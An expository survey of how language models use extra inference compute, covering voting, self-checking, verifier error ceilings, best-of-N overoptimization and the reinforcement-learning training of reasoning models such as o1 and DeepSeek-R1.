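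Counting five times as many votes changed almost nothing, while self-checking improved on the vote in all four tests. One AIME question, which asks how many triples of non-negative integers satisfy two equations, shows why. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so more votes would not have made 601 the most common answer. Self-checking gave the correct solution a score of 98%, compared with 36% for the most common answer and 76% for the best-scoring wrong one.

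Self-checking used far more computation than the votes in the table, since checking each of 200 solutions 50 times takes 10,000 checks. But on AIME, a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than one over 50, so giving the vote a similar amount of computation would not have closed the gap.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi found that, on questions for which at least one sample was correct, the judge's accuracy rose with the number of samples, even though it had more wrong solutions to reject. They call this implicit scaling. They explain it by saying that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, which is easier to recognise than one that reaches the right answer with gaps in its reasoning.

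The method's scores depend heavily on how it checks solutions. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-checking scored 457 on MATH, slightly below the vote. When the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the Pro model's solutions, the AIME score was still 7, but the MATH score fell to 456 and LiveBench Math to 119, about the same as voting. *V₁* (2026) also has models compare their solutions in pairs, because models that judge solutions one at a time tend to accept wrong ones.

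A full run took about 130 million tokens per question, or $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks cut this to about $200. Because of the expense, each score in the table comes from a single run. The difference on AIME is four questions. On the olympiad questions in LiveBench Math, self-checking did slightly worse than voting. The accuracy curves were still rising at 200 samples, so the experiment doesn't show where this method levels off.

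### Weighting the votes

Giving more weight to the samples in which the model was more confident takes much less compute. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute confidence from the model's next-token probabilities. Confidence is high when nearly all the probability falls on one token. They average it over part of the solution, such as the last 2,048 tokens, and either weight the votes by this average or discard the least confident samples before voting.

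With 512 samples per question, weighting votes by average confidence, without discarding any, never changed the plain vote's accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points in 14 combinations of model and test. Keeping only the most confident tenth, judged by the end of each solution, had larger effects. It raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, where a single sample scored 91.8%, and raised a smaller DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on a Harvard-MIT competition. It helped in 11 of the 14 combinations and hurt in three, with the worst drop taking GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. A version that stops generating unpromising solutions early used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than ordinary voting.

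The benefit seems to vanish with fewer samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the results with 512 samples, because keeping the most confident tenth of 512 leaves about 51 votes, while a tenth of eight is less than one. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that weighting and mild filtering also changed the vote only marginally at 128 samples.

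Althoubi also examined whether voting helps reasoning models less. Qwen3 can answer with or without a long chain of thought, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to agree, which makes errors harder to outvote. For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH, the probability of agreement rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the model got right less than half the time, by an average factor of 2.7. On MATH, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes.

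Training for reasoning can also reduce coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a finding from several groups that training raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Repeated sampling helps less when training makes a model more consistent in this way.

### Writing a new answer from the samples

Voting uses only the final answers. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the example of a correct sub-derivation in a solution that later goes wrong, which neither voting nor best-of-N can use. A model that reads all the samples and writes its own solution could use it.

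Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a problem and give its own final answer, with a reward if that answer was correct. On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 35.7% of the time, a vote over eight 45.9%, and the trained aggregator 50.0%. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time. The same model without the extra training scored 44.9%, so the gain over voting came from the training. Best-of-N scored 40.4%, worse than voting, even with a reward model of 72 billion parameters.

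The aggregator's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes. On three of the four competitions tested, it did better with eight solutions than voting did with 16. When the solutions came from a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, it also beat voting, by 0.8 to 8.4 points. Because an aggregator can combine parts of several failed attempts, its accuracy can exceed the coverage of its samples.

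Other methods train the sampling and the aggregation together. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) rewards the samples for containing at least one correct answer and the aggregator for getting the final answer right, which encourages more varied attempts. In *SPIRAL* (2026), the model writes eight solutions, combines them in sets of four into new ones, and can repeat the process. Accuracy improved more with additional computation under this procedure than under majority voting.

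### Levelling off in Hex and in language

The gains from search in Hex also levelled off when Jones held the network fixed and let it search more positions, so fixed models plateau in games as well as in language. Better training raises the plateau in both domains, as the three sizes of Minerva show for voting.

With unlimited time, a search in Hex would in principle find the best move even if the network initially gave it a low probability, because the search can reach finished games, whose results correct the network's mistaken estimates. A majority vote has no such correction, so with unlimited samples it returns the answer the model was already most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

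In a game search, earlier simulations guide later ones. In repeated sampling, every sample comes from the same distribution, so the first 999 samples do nothing to improve the thousandth. Repeated aggregation restores some of this guidance because each round starts from the previous round's solutions.

An exact checker removes the limit on voting without any tree search, because it can find a correct answer however rare it is among the samples. On programming tasks with reliable tests, this makes it possible to use correct answers that are too rare to win a vote. Self-checking falls between voting and exact checking. Gemini picked out the only solution that gave the correct answer, 601, but on LiveBench Reasoning it selected a correct answer for only 97 of the 137 questions where it had produced one.

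## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Few questions that people ask a language model can be checked as reliably as the result of a Go game. Developers instead use a verifier that is usually right, such as a set of software tests, a trained reward model or another language model. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, drawing more samples also increases the chance that it will accept one.

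### A ceiling on resampling

The simplest procedure samples answers until the verifier accepts one, and returns that answer. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Each sample then has three possible outcomes:

- it is correct and passes, with probability p;
- it is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f;
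- it is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the program tries again.

A failed sample doesn't change the odds for the next one. Whenever the program stops, its answer is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), then 69% of the answers that pass are correct when the model is right 10% of the time (p = 0.1), but only 17% are when it is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01). In the second case, 1,000 samples almost certainly include a correct answer, but wrong answers that pass outnumber right ones by about five to one.

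A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05) multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 20, and drawing more samples doesn't raise those odds further. If only 1% of the model's answers are correct (p = 0.01), reaching 90% accuracy requires a verifier that accepts at most about one in 900 wrong answers. So the harder the problem is for the model, the more reliable the verifier has to be.

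*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also gives the accuracy for a limited number of samples N, which is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a sample passes. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, accuracy is 7.7% after 10 samples and 16.8% after 100. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower accuracy by at most N × f, so experiments with few samples can make a verifier look almost perfect. For example, if a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, false acceptances lower accuracy by at most one percentage point with ten samples.

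The formula assumes samples are independent and that p and f stay fixed for a given problem. It also assumes the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but real verifiers do. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. If the verifier accepts only a share τ of correct answers, the ceiling becomes τp / (τp + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the ceiling falls from 69% to 53%. Making a verifier stricter usually lowers both f and τ, so it raises the ceiling only if f falls by a larger factor than τ. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines this trade-off with coverage to work out how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

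The formula applies to one problem at a time. If half the problems in a benchmark have p = 0.19 and half have p = 0.01, the average p is 0.1, but the average ceiling is 50%, below the 69% that the formula gives for p = 0.1.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally *Inference Scaling fLaws*), measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to determine which solutions were correct. They collected at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

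Many programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by a small model, CodeGen-6B, returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on empty inputs or took too long on large ones. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ exercises, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

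Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Resampling could not raise a model's accuracy above that of its passing programs, so with these tests as the verifier, these models could not match one GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited samples.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, since a model that writes correct programs less often (a lower p) has a lower ceiling even if wrong programs pass at the same rate f for every model. Iyengar replicated the work on both benchmarks and on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass. Weak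 models therefore seem to have lower ceilings because they write so many more wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored a correct solution as a gain of 1, a wrong solution that passed the verifier as a loss, and no solution as zero. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even with no penalty for computation.

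Their theoretical model explains why later attempts are riskier. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, they classed 58% of the exercises as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The original tests passed a quarter of the wrong programs. The following chances come from those values:

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Exercise is easy | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes |
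|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% |

The model solves most easy exercises on its first attempt, so an exercise that needs a third attempt is almost certainly hard. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct solution, the third attempt has a negative expected value, and the program should stop after two. If the penalty is ten times the reward, even the first attempt isn't worth making. If the penalty is less than about 0.6 times the reward, another attempt is always worth making.

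The best number of attempts therefore depends heavily on the application, and it also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Cohere Command models, the error rate rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

### When the highest score is a mistake

If a model samples until a verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy on a given problem at worst plateaus, but the accuracy of best-of-N can fall as N grows. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so a larger N lets it select more extreme scores. Iyengar proves that, as N grows, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest possible scores.

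Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.99, one in a thousand is wrong but scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer, is then right 96% of the time with 10 samples, 90% with 100, 37% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 5,000. Accuracy falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that scores 1. The scores still contain enough information to answer almost every question correctly, since picking at random among all answers that score above 0.9 would be right 99.7% of the time.

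Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI observed a decline of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They introduced a set of math problems called GSM8K and fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions had reached the right answer. Using the verifier to choose among 100 solutions from a 6-billion-parameter model gave slightly better results than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

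Verification helped about as much as training a model 30 times larger, and this equivalence was measured directly. Generating and checking 100 solutions took roughly 200 times as much computation as one answer from the small model, or about seven times as much as one from the large model.

Accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They improved results by taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifiers may have relied on coarse heuristics.

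Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same kind of decline for reward models that predict which of two responses people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for their experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and provided the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used them to choose the best of n responses. The true score R followed a simple curve:

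R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected responses depart from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β reflect the initial benefit of selection and how quickly errors in the reward model cancel it, respectively. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines, even while the score assigned by the reward model keeps rising.

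Because d depends on the logarithm of n, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then validated it with the experiment at 60,000. Reward models reached higher peaks when they were larger or trained on more data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

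In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak true score depends on the amount of training data. They treated the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. That score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

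That growth is very slow. If the fitted curve continued, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and gives a figure of only 150 million. Both experiments used a model's preferences in place of human ones and didn't test whether answers were correct.

### Limiting the damage

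Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically why best-of-N first improves and then degrades. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far it falls short of the best possible answer is

C/N + ε√N

Here C measures how rare good answers are, and equals 1/p when answers are either right or wrong. The verifier's mean squared error on the model's answers is ε². Drawing more samples shrinks C/N, because a good answer is more likely to appear, but it also makes the verifier more likely to badly overrate one of the candidates. The two effects balance when N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε raises the useful number of samples by only about 60%.

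Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow like ε√N in some cases. The invented example with scores of 0.99 and 1 behaves this way. Its mean squared error is about 0.001, so ε√N reaches 1, meaning complete failure, at around 1,000 samples. Accuracy had dropped to 37% at that point.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cutoff and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that score further above it. Its settings limit how much more likely any answer can become than it was originally. A rare mistake with a perfect score therefore stays rare, however many samples the program draws. In the invented example, with its caution parameter set to 0.1, the method would be right about 99.7% of the time.

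When Huang and colleagues tested the cautious method on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, it helped most when the reward model was weak. With the smallest reward model and 8,192 samples, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because the researchers used its best setting but kept best-of-N at 8,192 samples.

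### Is checking easier than solving?

One reply to these problems is that checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this on web research. Its main benchmark, BrowseComp, consists of questions about facts that are hard to find. One question asks for a video game from 1992 whose series meets several conditions, such as the fifth game being the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may take many searches, but anyone who has a title can check the conditions one by one.

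GLM-4.5, an open model, made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. Zeng and colleagues compared more searching with more checking. A majority vote over eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the attempts to 32 raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Having the model check the original eight answers, and weighting the votes by its confidence, raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 more calls.

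The test used 100 questions, so the difference between 40.8% and 45% is about four questions. Another model, K2, showed the same pattern. Its score rose from about 10% to 15.2% with about 370 additional calls for searching, and to 18% with 77 for checking.

Checking still left many correct answers unused. With 32 attempts per question, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions, but a system that used extra computation for both searching and checking scored 54.0%. A check that takes less work than searching can still accept wrong answers, and the ceiling depends on how often it does.

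The difference in effort also varies by task. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. Zeng and colleagues point out that checking is harder for some tasks. For example, proving that a program has no security flaws can be much harder than writing it. The work needed can also depend on whether somebody has found a good method for checking. Multiplying both sides of AB = C by a few random vectors almost always reveals an incorrect matrix product, with a fraction of the computation needed to multiply the matrices. Zeng and colleagues wrongly list matrix multiplication as a task where checking takes as much work as solving.

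### Better judges and their own mistakes

Another reply is that verifiers will improve along with the models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reports that, in tests on MATH, a larger trained verifier was always more accurate than a smaller one, and that both improved with more training data.

But a more accurate verifier isn't necessarily more useful to the solver, the model whose answers it checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to factual questions. They measured the share of accepted answers that were correct and subtracted the solver's accuracy without a verifier. This difference predicted fairly well the gains from actually resampling with up to ten attempts, although it can overstate the limit of those gains when problems vary in difficulty.

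Models that were better at solving problems were generally also more accurate judges. But they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or their own model family. As a result, better solvers gained no more from checking their own work than weaker ones did. They were more useful for checking models from other families, and the benefit shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more similar. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

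Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their explanation would fit the large gains from self-checking in Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predates such reasoning models. The study covered open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it offers only indirect evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

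### Judges that make different mistakes

Combining several judges would help a lot if their errors were independent. Suppose five judges each accept 5% of wrong answers, and an answer passes if at least three accept it. About 0.12% of wrong answers would then pass. With p = 0.01, the ceiling would rise from 17% to 90%, provided correct answers still passed.

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to 500 MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models. A majority vote can't remove errors that most judges share, and it can even make results worse. Suppose a third of wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts 70% of those, 5% of other wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If p = 0.3, a single judge gives a ceiling of 59%. A very large panel accepts almost every correct answer and almost every deceptive one,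 which lowers the ceiling to 56%.

Extra judges lower the ceiling when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar found this with real judges on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using a second model to write solutions has a similar limitation. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly struggled with the same problems.

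Checking answers with a calculator or by running code is more promising, because these tools don't share a language model's misconceptions. *T1* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting with two equally likely answers, that using a tool to filter out wrong answers raises the accuracy of best-of-N. If such a tool caught 80% of the wrong answers that a judge with f = 0.05 would otherwise accept, f would fall to 0.01, and the ceiling formula would give 50% instead of 17% for p = 0.01.

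The best way to divide computation between solving and checking depends on the models, the verifier and the budget. Iyengar compared several simple rules, such as always using the strongest model or adding more judges, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in at least one setting. A method that first estimated the solvers' and verifiers' error rates from a small set of labelled examples came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every allocation test.

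## How do o1 and its successors use extra compute without tree search?

OpenAI's o1 uses extra compute by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers, which is simpler than the voting, best-of-N and tree search procedures that developers run around a language model. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of the model on September 12, 2024, attributes this to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The announcement doesn't mention tree search, but it says that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one wasn't working.

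### What OpenAI disclosed

Two charts in the announcement show o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with compute, one with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other with the compute used for thinking at test time. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, so a straight line means that each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points.

However, the compute axes have no numbers, so readers can't tell how many points a doubling of compute adds, or whether the charts cover a tenfold or a thousandfold range. With numbers, readers could work out how much extra reinforcement learning has the same effect as ten times more thinking, much as Jones did for Hex. They still couldn't work out the training equivalent that Brown quotes for poker and Go, because the charts don't vary the size of the underlying language model.

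The announcement does give AIME scores for three models:

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, an early version | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

A single answer from o1 was right far more often than a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o. This doesn't isolate the effect of thinking for longer, because o1 also had extra training. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers from o1 and re-ranked them with a learned scoring function, the score reached 93%. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

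OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each problem, the system sampled many programs, then used the public tests, tests written by the model and a learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Repeated sampling therefore still helped a model that already used long chains of thought.

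OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The most useful public account of how to train such a model is DeepSeek's, for its R1 model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential". Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely o1's training resembles R1's.

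### Sixteen attempts at every question

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, some of which used examples that people had edited. R1-Zero is the clearer illustration because its training used only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and prompted it to reason first and then answer, with no advice on how to reason.

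The model writes 16 outputs for each question. Fixed rules reward an output if its final answer matches the known one or its program passes the tests. A second reward, with equal weight, is given for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. No person or model scores the reasoning. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs.

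The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), because it compares each output with the others for the same question. If output *i* has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives:

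| Correct outputs out of 16 | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success has a large effect, and a question that the model always or never solves has none.

Training then changes the network to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ_i be the new probability of output *i* divided by its old one. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

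min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability much further in a single update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself. The weight on D, β, was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

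Every part of an output gets the same advantage, including any wrong turns in an output that ends correctly. Training can still make useful habits more common if they appear more often in correct outputs. In the group with 4 correct outputs, suppose that 8 outputs check their arithmetic and 3 of them are correct, while only 1 of the other 8 is correct. The outputs that check then have an average advantage of +0.29, and the others have −0.29. Training therefore makes checking more common, although nobody asked for it, and checking makes outputs longer.

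During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, while its average response grew steadily longer. Accuracy and length jumped around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an output to 65,536 tokens. The network was also changing, so the parallel growth doesn't prove that longer responses caused the higher accuracy. OpenAI's chart of test-time compute is more direct evidence on that point.

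### Training without a value function

PPO, which developers had usually used for this kind of training, needs a value function to predict the final reward from an unfinished output. DeepSeek dropped the value function, partly because it would have been about as large as the language model. The company also found the prediction inherently difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, whereas a Go player can't take back a bad move.

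A comparison of PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a smaller model, supports this. PPO has a setting, λ, that determines how much it relies on value estimates for intermediate points. At the usual λ of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the value function serves only as a baseline for the actual final reward, PPO did nearly as well. GRPO uses the average reward of the 16 outputs as its baseline, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of unfinished outputs.

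### Search inside one text

DeepSeek's training questions include the 24 game, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. Given 4, 4, 10 and 10, a model's chain of thought could start with 10 + 10 + 4 = 24, which leaves a 4 unused. The model could then multiply 10 × 10 to get 100, divide by 4 to get 25, and subtract the other 4 to get 21, which is wrong. It could then return to 100, subtract 4 to get 96, and divide by the other 4 to get 24.

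This short text contains most of the steps of a tree search. The model tries a continuation, rejects the result, returns to an intermediate position (100) and takes another branch. No program stores a tree, because the earlier positions remain in the text. The model can also use its failed attempts, which remain there too, whereas in repeated sampling each attempt starts afresh. But nothing forces the model to explore neglected branches, the way visit counts do in AlphaGo Zero's search. The model may abandon a good approach too early or approve a bad one. It also has to make its attempts one after another, within a maximum length.

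R1-Zero's outputs contain passages of this kind. In one, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots and had reached a fourth-degree polynomial. It then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000.

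These counts are weak evidence of search, since longer responses contain more words of every kind, and a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. The habit also may not have come from reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what such behaviour contributes by altering a model's text as it was written. They used a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it trained with GRPO. The training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the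 gain from training. It also nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

Part of the improvement came from changing only the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later substitutions added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce that benefit with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", so what the trained model chose to write at particular points mattered more than how often it paused. In one example, the base model misses an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checks for it and gets the right answer.

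The experiment is good evidence that a few decisions redirect the whole solution, as the choice of branch does in a tree. It doesn't show how many of those decisions involve going back rather than choosing a better method in the first place. So o1 and R1-Zero only partly search in the narrow sense, because they evaluate and backtrack in words, without a reliable procedure for either.

### Is imitation enough?

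Developers could try to skip the rewards and train a model to imitate long solutions that already contain checks and corrections. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, by Setlur and colleagues, compares this approach with methods that learn from a signal of correctness. It scores solutions on both accuracy and speed. A solution gets one point for every token left in a budget of H tokens when it reaches the correct answer, and no points if it never does. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that reaches the answer after 600 scores about 400 points.

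The imitator learns from *n* correct expert solutions, and the other learner from *n* of the base model's own solutions, each labelled with its reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Setlur and colleagues prove that in the worst case imitation falls short of the best expert by at least H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most H/n. If the token budget H and the amount of data n both grow fourfold, the first bound doubles and the second stays the same. The gap between the two methods therefore grows as √H when data grows in proportion to the budget.

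The proof requires that the base model's solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing one well above its own average. Under these conditions, a model trained by imitation copies an inefficient mixture of styles, while one trained with rewards can pick out the good solutions. The maximum score grows in proportion to H, so the gap between the two shrinks as a share of that maximum, and the theorem doesn't imply an ever-growing difference in percentage accuracy.

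The experiments support verification more than reinforcement learning. In a toy task, reinforcement learning beat imitation when solutions varied a lot, but lost when they varied little. On MATH, training by reinforcement learning with long outputs would have taken too much compute, so Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N with a trained verifier. This method used test-time compute about eight times as efficiently as a model that imitated sequences of failed attempts followed by a correct one.

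Imitation can still work well when the teacher is much stronger. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1's training had produced, and reports that these models reason well. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only experts that stay close to the base model. The verifier also contributed, since DeepSeek had used it to train the teacher and to discard wrong solutions.

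### Does the training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared the coverage of open models before and after the training, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of samples. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

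An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. Training raises this chance to 60% for four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%. But the trained model can never solve more than 80% of the problems, however many attempts it gets, while the base model solves more than that, on average, with 32 attempts per problem.

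Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. A model trained to imitate R1, by contrast, had clearly wider coverage than its base model.

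Even if this account is right, the training is valuable. In the invented example, somebody has to recognise the one correct answer among 32 from the base model, while the trained model needs no checker and gives a single answer that is right 60% of the time on most problems. The objection matters more for the comparison with Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its search kept supplying better moves to learn from. In GRPO, the model learns only from its own attempts. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer 1.6% of the time.

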